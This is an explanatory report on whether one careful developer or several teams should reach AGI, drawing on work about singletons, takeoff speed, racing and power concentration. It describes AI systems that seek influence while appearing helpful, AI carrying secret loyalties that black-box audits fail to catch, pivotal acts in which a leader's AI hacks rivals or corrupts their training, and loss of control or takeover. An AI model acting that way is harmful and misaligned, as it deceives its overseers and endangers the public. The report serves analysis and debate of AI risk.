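# Should one moral developer win the race to AGI, or should several teams reach it together?

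## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people do. In this report, a developer is an organisation that can train AI at or near the best level of its time. A handful of developers are trying to build AGI, and people who study the risks disagree about how that race should end. Some want the most careful developer to build AGI first, far enough ahead to work safely and to restrain the others. Others want several well-resourced teams to build it at roughly the same time, so that no single team can impose its values on everyone, hide its mistakes or take permanent control.

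People who can influence the race have to decide which developers to help. Suppose one developer is ahead and a government minister trusts it. She could help it stay ahead, for instance by giving it priority access to scarce chips and protecting its secrets from theft. Or she could help its rivals keep up by spreading computing power among them or making the leader share what it has learned. A donor faces the same choice on a smaller scale, and so does an engineer with two job offers.

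Developers discuss the choice too. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described to his staff three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, a second-hand account, lists them as an international body that audits AI systems before release, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single developer whose self-improving AI makes it powerful enough to deprive its rivals of hardware. Altman called the single-developer outcome "terrible". He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. These statements are consistent, because a company that fears a single winner has a reason to keep up with any competitor that might become one.

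### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Many researchers expect it to follow AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each improved system makes the next improvement faster. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had this in mind when he wrote in autumn 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

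Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend, and those intentions can differ. If a company trains a system to carry out its chief executive's orders and the system does so perfectly, it is aligned in the technical sense but may still create a political problem. The AI analyst Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares a government that depends on such a system to a state staffed by foreign double agents.

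A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A developer six months ahead can stop for four months to test a system and still be in front, provided its rivals do not speed up. A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to dominate everyone else. Cotra sketches two ways a company might turn a lead into such an advantage. It could sell its AI until the police and the army depend on the company for their only defence against AI-enabled attacks. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to design weapons that threaten even the US military.

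In a single-winner (unipolar) outcome, one developer reaches AGI far enough ahead of the others to shape what follows. In a several-team (multipolar) outcome, two or more developers reach it at about the same time and none can dominate.

### The singleton and lock-in

A single winner might become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can exert effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

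Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It could also be a moral code that enforces itself. If enough agents favour those who follow the code, and can check who does, everyone else has a reason to join. A singleton could contain many different people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policies.

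According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. His leading example is arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. Another is a state or small group gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else. That group might itself form a singleton, but a singleton set up beforehand by broader agreement could have shared the benefits more fairly. So a person can favour a singleton and still oppose letting the winner of a race to AGI become one.

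Bostrom mainly worries that the singleton will be bad. "All the eggs are in one basket," he writes. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene. Its people can leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere and press for reform. These protections stop working under a bad singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger, but the agency with all the power would then have to maintain the checks on its own errors.

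Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or rulers become very hard to change. Bostrom thought a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge from forming. But either can exist without the other. A democratic singleton could keep its policies open to revision, and a few great powers could lock in an arrangement between themselves without any of them ruling the others. In Bostrom's opinion, intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton of some type eventually, partly because human societies have tended to merge into larger units, from bands to nation states and international bodies. That trend is compatible with long periods in which several powers coexist.

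### Four variables

Arguments about one winner or many teams often run together four things that can vary separately.

Whether several teams reach AGI together depends on both the number of teams and how far apart they are in time. If one of ten teams is two years ahead, the race may effectively have a single winner, whereas two teams a week apart are real rivals.

The kind of body running a single project also matters, because a company, a national programme and a consortium of many governments answer to different people. Among the endings Altman described to his staff, the merged laboratory and the all-powerful firm both leave one team at the front, but he condemned only the firm. Cotra likewise objects to private companies holding the power of nation states. A reader of her essay replied that governments were more likely to take over the AI companies, partly or fully, and that this would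 also concentrate power.

The last term is the quality of the leader, which includes both good intentions and technical competence. A well-intentioned developer without the competence could produce an AI that no one controls, and a competent developer without good intentions could produce one that faithfully serves a tyrant. The word "moral" describes only the developer's intentions, which may change after it wins.

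Because all four can vary, "one winner" and "many teams" could each describe an outcome almost anyone would welcome or one almost anyone would fear.

| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | A careful and competent developer uses its lead to solve alignment, restrains reckless projects and accepts outside checks | A developer with bad aims or poor judgement gets far ahead, and nobody can correct or remove it |
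| Many teams | Competent teams examine each other's work and keep to shared limits, and none can dominate | Rivals cut safety work to keep pace, and any one of them may release a system it cannot control |

It is easy to win the argument by comparing the good case in one row with the bad case in the other. A fairer comparison weighs all four cells by how likely they are and how much they matter. A toy calculation makes the structure plain. Let p be the chance that the leader proves careful and competent, and q the chance that a field of several teams behaves well. Score a good outcome as 1 in either row and a bad several-team outcome as 0. Score a bad single winner as −k, where k measures how much worse it is than a race gone wrong. Backing the leader then has the higher expected value when p − (1 − p)k is greater than q, which rearranges to:

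p > (q + k) / (1 + k)

If q is 0.5 and the two bad outcomes are equally bad (k = 0), the leader needs only a better than 50% chance of being good. If k is 1, it needs better than 75%, and if k is 3, better than 87.5%. Someone who fears lock-in above all will set k high, since a bad singleton allows no second attempt. But a reckless race can also end permanently, for example in human extinction, and someone who gives that weight will set k near or below zero. This calculation also assumes that helping the leader produces a single winner and that helping its rivals keeps them level, neither of which is assured.

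### Why the speed of progress matters

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI improves around the time of AGI, which researchers call the speed of takeoff. Suppose some measure of an AI system's ability, for example the amount of research it completes in a day, doubles every d months. A developer three months ahead then has a system 2^(3/d) times as productive as its rival's. If doubling takes a year, the leader's advantage is about 19%, which a rival might make up with a larger budget. The same three-month lead makes the leader's system twice as productive if doubling takes three months, eight times as productive if it takes one month, and about 64 times as productive if it takes two weeks.

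Cotra applies the same reasoning to the companies of 2026, which she estimates are within a few months of each other. She argues that once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company a few months ahead has a good chance of quickly building AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. The gap in time may also widen, because the leader has better AI doing its research, or shrink, if rivals copy or steal the leader's work.

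A large gap in ability does not automatically produce a gap in power. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander compares nuclear weapons with stealth bombers. A country without the atomic bomb had only ordinary bombs, because there was no weapon in between. But when the United States built stealth aircraft, its enemies had planes that were only slightly less stealthy. He expects AI to resemble the bomber, so a country two years behind would have a slightly worse model rather than none. The exception is a very fast takeoff, in which a system that crosses some threshold improves itself almost without limit and a six-month gap could be decisive overnight.

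Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, draws a related distinction between how quickly AI's abilities grow and how quickly its effects on the world do. An AI that outthinks every engineer may still have to wait for factories to be built. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. His estimates for takeoff as a whole depended heavily on how much computation AGI would need. Assuming it would need less than his central estimate, he gave roughly a 40% chance to a takeoff of under a year and 90% to one of under ten years. The range is too wide for anyone to know in advance whether a three-month lead will matter.

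If takeoff is slow, a lead of a few months is too short for a trustworthy developer to restrain the others for long, or for an untrustworthy one to seize control. Fast takeoff raises both the value of a good winner and the danger of a bad one. But Alexander notes that if a system leaps from slightly above human ability to something godlike, its makers have no chance to find the faults at one level before it reaches the next. The leader is therefore least likely to keep control of its system under the conditions in which a lead matters most. Cotra notes that keeping several companies level would limit the power of each, but it would be hard to engineer precisely, and the tighter race would leave less slack for alignment work.

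### From the singleton to OpenAI

In his note, Bostrom treated AI as one of several technologies that might give one agency a decisive lead. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) focused on AI. He argued that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI surprisingly quickly, that it would be very hard to control, and that the control problem therefore had to be solved for the first one. On this view, it matters a great deal who the first developer is and what habits it has. In 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

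On 25 May that year Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly coming, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the strongest AI laboratory. The message is in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a collection of emails made public largely through Musk's later lawsuit. A month later Altman proposed that the new laboratory should create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". The proposal combined both sides of the dispute, since the laboratory was to win the race and then spread the power that winning brought.

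In its public announcement in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) still combined the two aims, saying that it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest, and that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day, reproduces the announcement with the qualification "as is possible safely", which is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site. Fortune (2015) noted on the day of the launch that commercial interests guided much AI research at companies such as Google and Facebook, which seemed to worry the founders.

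OpenAI's founders were blunter in private. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. A month later Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted the positive case for a magazine's fact checker. If many agents had about the same capabilities, he argued, they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he added that he would not claim to have all the answers. In January, a correspondent had warned Musk that publishing AI code could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, conceded in reply that if takeoff were very fast and safe AI harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as AGI came nearer, and Musk agreed.

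The founders' fear of a single winner soon extended to each other. In a later email, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk's motives remain in dispute. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* that OpenAI's lawyers told the court he had wanted control of the company for himself, while Musk testified that his initial majority would have shrunk as more shareholders joined. The emails are better evidence than what either side said in court because the founders wrote them before the dispute got there, though people recruiting allies and money also have reasons to sound high-minded.

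Altman still describes a single winner as a danger. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), he said on a podcast in July 2026 that it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined. He granted that this might make people somewhat safer in the short term, but he still expected it to end in disaster.

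## The case for one careful developer winning

The case for a single winner begins with Altman's concession that one might make people somewhat safer in the short term. When several developers are equally far along, the first to stop and check its work falls behind, so a careful developer has to choose between its standards and its place in the race. A developer with a lead can stop to check its work without losing its place.

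The idea of a race with one winner arose when theorists expected AI to improve itself very fast. Some imagined a machine that would think at the clock speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second, and redesign itself within hours. Rivals would have no time to catch up, and humanity would get only one attempt at aligning the machine. OpenAI's early lead in language models made a single winner seem even more plausible.

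### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Making very capable AI safe takes time, and much of the work has to wait until such AI is close.
2. Only a developer with a lead can take that time without a less careful rival overtaking it.
3. A careful developer with a lead would spend it on safety.
4. The AI it built could then stop reckless developers from causing a catastrophe.

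If all four are true, people who want AGI to go well should help the most careful developer get ahead and stay ahead.

Nobody knows how much time the safety work would take. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), ranks strategies by how much time they would provide for it. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government acting alone one to three. A leading company relying on its own lead would have two to nine months, and Greenblatt expects it would quickly hand the work over to AI systems, with results that might be "janky". A commenter on *The Checklist*, a post about what safe AI development involves, wanted far longer than those nine months. They wanted more than three years between the arrival of AI that can replace human researchers and the point at which competition forces developers to build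 something far beyond human ability.

It may not be possible to do all the safety research before AGI is close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but set out two reasons its supporters give. Findings about weak systems may not hold for stronger ones, and stronger systems could do much of the safety research themselves. If that is right, a month of work near AGI could achieve more than a year long before it, and the leading developers will have the best systems to study.

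Governments could also provide this time, even if no developer has a lead, by agreeing to slow everyone down, as in Greenblatt's ten-year plan. Without an enforceable agreement, a lead is essential. The developer must also know how long its lead is, which is difficult because rivals keep their progress secret. If it believes it is six months ahead when it is really two, it will take more time than it has.

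A careful developer also has to stop racing at the right moment. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is a plan for an imaginary company, Magma, that wants to avoid disasters such as an AI takeover. Under this plan, Magma should scale up its AI's capabilities aggressively until AI greatly accelerates AI research, for example by more than three times. Meanwhile, it should spend most of its safety resources on preparation: warning others about the risks, getting ready to draw safety research out of AI systems, and building extreme security. Then it might automate its work safely, join a long coordinated pause, or self-destruct.

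For most of this period, Magma would look to an outsider like any other company in the race. It proves its care only by slowing down, and by then its supporters have already helped to put it in front. They are betting that it will slow down, and whether any existing developer would do so depends on who controls it and how those people have behaved so far.

The argument also needs all four premises above to be true. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of Google's April 2025 safety plan, listing eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. At 90% each, it is 66%. Some failures are worse than others. If the favoured developer never gains a lead, the world has an ordinary race,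 but if it gains one and does not use it for safety, its supporters have created the dangerous single winner they wanted to prevent.

### How a leader could stop the others

Stopping reckless developers could involve anything from persuasion to force. At the mild end, a leader could give away its safety methods, or show governments how dangerous its own systems are so that they regulate everyone. The commenter on *The Checklist* suggests using large amounts of AI labour on such demonstrations, to make people more willing to accept the sacrifices that coordination requires.

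In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that the United States, rather than a particular company, should reach superintelligence first and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that he does not explain how this would work. They argue that China would have to refrain from starting a war to prevent the American lead, and would then have to accept rules that Washington preferred, unless the United States could disarm it without unacceptable losses.

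A leader's most forceful options include cutting off its rivals' chip supply, as in the ending that Altman called terrible. Its AI could also break into their computers and delete their models, or quietly corrupt their training so that the models never work well. Some alignment researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a step that permanently removes the threat from other projects. A company that sabotaged foreign laboratories without a government's authority would be committing crimes and might provoke a war, so it would be hard to call that company careful.

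Most of the lawful methods are also too slow for a company with a lead of a few months. Passing laws, winning elections and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips all take years. The company might find that only a cyberattack would be fast enough. But the defences that protect society from a hostile AI would also keep the careful leader's AI out of its rivals' computers.

Any restraint would also have to last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about a proposal for states to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Better algorithms and chips steadily shrink the data centre that a dangerous system needs, so threats against large data centres can only delay progress. A single leader would face the same problem. It would have to monitor a growing number of ever smaller projects, or help create an institution that could.

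### Fewer projects to steal from

A single leading project also gives thieves fewer targets. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that America's leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies generally reach level two or three, and that a quick fix over a few months is unlikely to raise them to level four or five.

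Suppose each project has a 10% chance a year of losing its best model to thieves, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 41%, compared with 10% for a single project. This comparison somewhat understates the risk to a single project, because every intelligence service would concentrate on it, though its owners could also concentrate their defence spending there.

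Theft matters to this argument because it spreads dangerous capabilities to people who may have no interest in safety and destroys the lead that was supposed to give the developer more time. But reducing the number of projects doesn't prevent deliberate release, because even a single developer can make its model available to everyone by publishing it.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will misjudge what is safe. Rendall and colleagues invoke the unilateralist's curse, in which several parties can each take a risky step alone, so the least cautious decides for everyone. Even if all the developers mean well, the one that most underestimates the danger will go ahead. With a single developer, only one judgement can go wrong, though there is also nobody else to notice if it does.

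### Losing control without a villain

Support also comes from writers who worry about what many advanced AI systems would do to a competitive economy. They describe people gradually losing control without any one company or machine seizing it.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that matter. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading a voter is easier than helping her work out what is true. In his scenario, AI makes people much better at pursuing the measurable goals. People correct the worst results for a while, but eventually the economy becomes too complicated for them to understand. A state that tries to slow down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, some AI systems may have learned to seek influence, and to appear helpful in order to get it. In a crisis, many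 of them could fail or turn against people at once.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story about a "production web." Several technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Firms that use it heavily outcompete those that do not, and managers gradually automate their own jobs. The automated firms trade mostly with each other, supply people with cheap goods, and move too fast for regulators to follow. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules loosen them to attract business. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI or company might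 not be enough.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why obedient AI might not prevent this. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because both depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, people stop earning wages and their spending loses its influence. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and the successful firms use their money to influence politics and culture in favour of more automation.

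In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' account, people grow richer while deciding less and less of what the economy does. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

One objection to these stories is that shareholders would still own the automated firms. If every firm's AI truly served its owners, they could tell it to leave the farmland alone. But owners might still fail to coordinate, since each might want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first. And someone with no shares and no saleable labour would have no AI working for her. Christiano assumes that alignment has failed, so his account cannot show that obedient AI would produce the same result. Kulveit and colleagues offer better evidence for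 that claim, though it is an argument about incentives and nobody has yet observed the full process.

These accounts only partly support the case for a single winner. A single developer might sell the same AI to thousands of firms, and those firms would still compete to automate. The winner would have to govern the economy as well as lead in AI to remove that pressure, which would make it close to Bostrom's singleton. Christiano notes that if takeoff is fast enough, the same basic problems could arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. Critch himself proposes reducing competitive pressure and building more cooperative ways for firms and states to deal with each other.

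*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A leader with enough authority to interrupt progress could therefore stop the process, but so could an agreement among several developers.

### Trying to win may destroy the care

Rendall and colleagues observe that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A developer trying to win is therefore under pressure to drop the practices that made people want it to win.

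Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to describe the damage racing does. A developer has a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built or released, and a safety range, the most capable AI it could handle safely. It stays safe as long as the frontier remains inside the range. It can use tests to detect when the frontier is about to leave the range, but it must then be able to stop. In a race it cannot stop, so the tests lose most of their value. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Competition pulls staff and computing power away from safety too.

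Supporters of a single winner reply that a lead is valuable because it relieves this pressure. Aschenbrenner writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader can give up part of it to do more alignment work. A leader could also lengthen its lead without working faster, through better security or limits on its rivals' chips. This argument holds if the lead is large and the leader feels secure. But the developer has to win that lead first, probably by racing, and a rival government may see limits on its chips as an attempt to dominate it. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has announced that it aims for global AI dominance while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

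Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that nobody should race, even out of self-interest. They write mostly about states, and they compare the payoffs as supporters of racing see them with the payoffs after taking account of the dangers:

| A country's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
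| Race, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. On the revised numbers, racing while the rival holds back is no better than mutual restraint, because winning may not bring dominance. A race between both sides is also worse than on the supporters' numbers, because of the risk of catastrophe. The revised numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

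In the revised table, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. So the case for restraint depends on whether racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability e if the country holds back and r if the country races. Holding back is then worth 3 − 3e and racing is worth 3 − 2r, so holding back is better when r is more than one and a half times e. For example, if the rival has a 20% chance of racing when the country holds back, holding back is better only if the country's racing would raise that chance above 30%.

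Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the effect is substantial. *Against Aschenbrenner* likewise argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps create that contest. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a country determined to win.

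The argument is weaker when applied to companies. Altman's reported instruction that OpenAI must not fall behind suggests that at least some companies would keep racing whatever a careful competitor did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. A careful company that drops out because of such a rival protects its principles but may leave less careful people in the lead.

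### A lead may not bring dominance

Winning the race may also gain a developer little if its rivals are only slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a developer at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can often catch up cheaply by training on the leader's outputs, and spies can steal the model. A frightened state might sabotage the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive.

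Self-improvement might give one developer a larger lead, but current methods are much slower than early theorists expected. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer three months ahead may not complete a single round of improvement before its rivals reach the same point. Two or three followers can also combine against a leader that none of them could resist alone. Because of considerations like these and the close competition of recent years, some people who once expected a single winner now expect several powerful AI systems.

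Very rapid self-improvement would widen a lead but, as Alexander noted, leave the leader less able to control its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a developer has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls its AI, so a runaway lead could end with no human in charge.

Supporters of a single winner can argue that a leader could do some good without dominating the world, by using a modest advantage to set safety standards or persuade governments to act. But if leads are that modest, a careful developer also loses less by coming second.

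### Perhaps nobody can build it safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, reject the choice between developers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody using anything like present methods can build superintelligence safely, whatever their intentions. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the book, explain that part of the difficulty is that training rewards an AI for what it does, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour, and the developer cannot tell which one it has created. If a careful company could not solve this problem, it would lose control in the same way as a careless one, and the sensible policy would be to stop everyone.

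Whether they are right depends on how much work alignment needs. If it needs almost none, even a careless developer will end up with an AI that obeys the developer, and who wins matters because of the winner's values. If alignment needs more time than the careful developer's lead provides, both developers fail. The winner's care prevents disaster only when the work takes longer than a hurried developer would spend but still fits within the careful developer's lead. Under Greenblatt's estimates for a leading company, the work can take no more than two to nine months. Someone who thinks alignment needs three years should expect the careful company to fail unless it can find more time.

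The leader might find that time by restraining its rivals first. This looks circular, because the leader would be relying on a powerful AI before making it safe. The commenter on *The Checklist* suggests that developers could use AI control, meaning methods for getting useful work from systems they do not fully trust, and have those systems help buy time. This would work only if AI could be strong enough to change what governments and rivals do, yet weak enough for people to contain.

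Rendall and colleagues are less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, and they see more hope in cooperation than in one developer winning. They recommend joint safety research between the United States and China, partly because it would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. Redwood Research's plan also allows that even a careful leader might be wrong to keep racing. Its imaginary company may end up seeking a long pause with everyone else, in which case its lead would mainly give it more influence when asking for one.

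## The case for several teams arriving together

Some people want several teams to reach AGI together mainly because a single developer strong enough to restrain every reckless rival could also ignore anyone who tried to restrain it. They doubt that anyone can pick a trustworthy winner in advance, and they want someone to be able to correct the winner if the pick was wrong.

Great power does not always last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the means of correcting it would fail. A company that grows too powerful today faces customers who can buy elsewhere and competitors who would gladly expose it. A government can break it up, and that government depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can refuse to cooperate. A single winner of the race to AGI might escape these checks one after another.

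### How a winner could become permanent

Competition pushes a company to sell its best systems, because customers will otherwise go to someone who does. A developer without competitors can keep its strongest AI for itself and sell the public something weaker, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Anthropic has already restricted one model, Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to a limited group of companies, as discussed in El Heraldo's column *Cinco nombres* (April 2026). Anthropic had a good reason, since attackers could have used the model to endanger banks and hospitals. But a company that wanted the advantage for itself would give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Anthropic at least had competitors who could build something similar.

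A winner with no competitors also has fewer people able to expose its wrongdoing. Engineers at a rival company understand the technology, and their employer profits from revealing a competitor's misconduct. Their absence matters most if someone gives an AI a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its users while covertly advancing the interests of one person or group. An army might adopt such a system and discover the problem only during a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar list secret loyalties as one of three main dangers. The other two are an AI workforce that openly obeys only an institution's leaders, and exclusive access for a few people to AI that excels in areas such as strategy, weapons design or hacking.

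*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the inner workings of test models caught few of those built with secret loyalties, though checks on the training data worked well. This somewhat weakens the case for relying on rivals to catch secret loyalties, because a competitor can buy a model and question it but usually can't inspect its training data. Former employees and official inspectors might be more useful.

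The winner's own government is the next obstacle. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the total comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. These figures come from the author's intuitions and a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the 23%.

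Having more Western companies would help most with the second route. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the US has only one president, with limited time, so a single project would probably work more closely with the government than any one of several would. The project would gain the government's money and legal powers, and the government would lose some of the independence it needs to supervise the project. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe a less visible form of this that already exists, in which public bodies exercise their authority through privately built software. To punish such a supplier, a minister might have to shut down software that her own department needs to operate.

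The last check is the need for other people's labour. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, observes that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, officials to administer them, and workers to fund them through taxes. Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks AI may remove this need, because machines could do the enforcing and administering and data centres could produce the revenue. A general with an obedient robot army could order it to fire on a crowd without needing any soldier's agreement. Kulveit and colleagues described people losing this leverage gradually and without anyone planning it, but a single winner could take it away on purpose.

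None of these steps is certain. Courts and voters could act while the police and army are still human, which may be for a long time if robots improve slowly. The sequence also assumes that the winner's AI obeys the winner, so progress on alignment makes a human takeover easier even though it makes a machine takeover less likely.

Some people would object to a single winner even if it never misused its power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. On this view, a developer that nobody can resist wrongs everyone else however well it behaves. Someone who expects an open race to end in human extinction may still accept that wrong as the lesser one.

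### Three kinds of lock-in

People who warn about lock-in may mean the lock-in of a ruler, a set of values or a group of companies. Having more teams would help prevent each to a different degree.

A ruler becomes locked in when nobody can remove him. Past dictators have grown old, and their guards have sometimes turned on them. A reliably loyal AI security force would not change sides, and it could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. Several independent centres of power make lock-in less likely because a would-be ruler has to defeat or win over all of them.

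Values can become locked in without a tyrant. If one developer's AI does most of the world's teaching, advising and research, the opinions its makers trained into it could spread everywhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gives a minor example in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He says a leading AI model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. A user who dislikes that answer can try another company's model, but if a single developer had won the race, there might not be one. A moral developer could cause this lock-in by acting on its convictions. If well-meaning people in 1700 had been able to fix humanity's values permanently, many would have included the acceptance of slavery. Having more teams helps only if their systems have different values, which is doubtful if they all learn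 from similar data.

Established companies can become entrenched when newcomers have no realistic way to compete. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) uses Western Union as its main example. The company bought up its rivals and dominated the American telegraph for decades. Sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England, so Americans paid about three times as much per word. State and federal regulators tried to increase competition but sometimes strengthened Western Union instead. Customers had no real alternative until a new technology arrived.

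Frazier thinks safety rules can protect established companies in much the same way. Drug companies must run expensive trials and wait for slow official reviews, which large firms can afford and small ones often can't. Regulators also tend to treat new risks more severely than familiar ones, so a safer new product may be delayed while a more dangerous old one stays on sale. AI rules that specify how to train or test a model could likewise preserve the methods leading companies used when the rules were written. If those companies helped write the rules, they would probably find them easy to follow.

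Companies can also use their influence to obtain weak rules. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Such an accord does little to keep newcomers out, but it suggests that the leading firms already have the close ties to government that critics of a single project fear.

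One objection to Frazier is that some safety rules work only if there are few developers and the authorities know who they are. Inspectors can regularly visit five companies but not five thousand, and an agreement to pause achieves little if an unknown company can carry on. Frazier grants that more laboratories could make loss of control or the theft of models more likely, and suggests that this is why the Biden administration reportedly considered keeping the number of leading firms low. But he thinks a concentrated industry would certainly stagnate, and he would rather risk the harms of competition.

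That comparison leaves out how bad each harm would be. Western Union's customers overpaid for decades, but they eventually got the telephone. People might never recover from losing control of a superintelligence, so even a small chance of it could be worse than the certainty of stagnation. Frazier is more convincing on how to help newcomers without weakening safety rules. He wants governments to open up large datasets, fund shared research on problems such as alignment, and offer start-ups cheap computing power. He also welcomes laws that make companies disclose safety information. Disclosure costs a small firm far less than a long approval process would.

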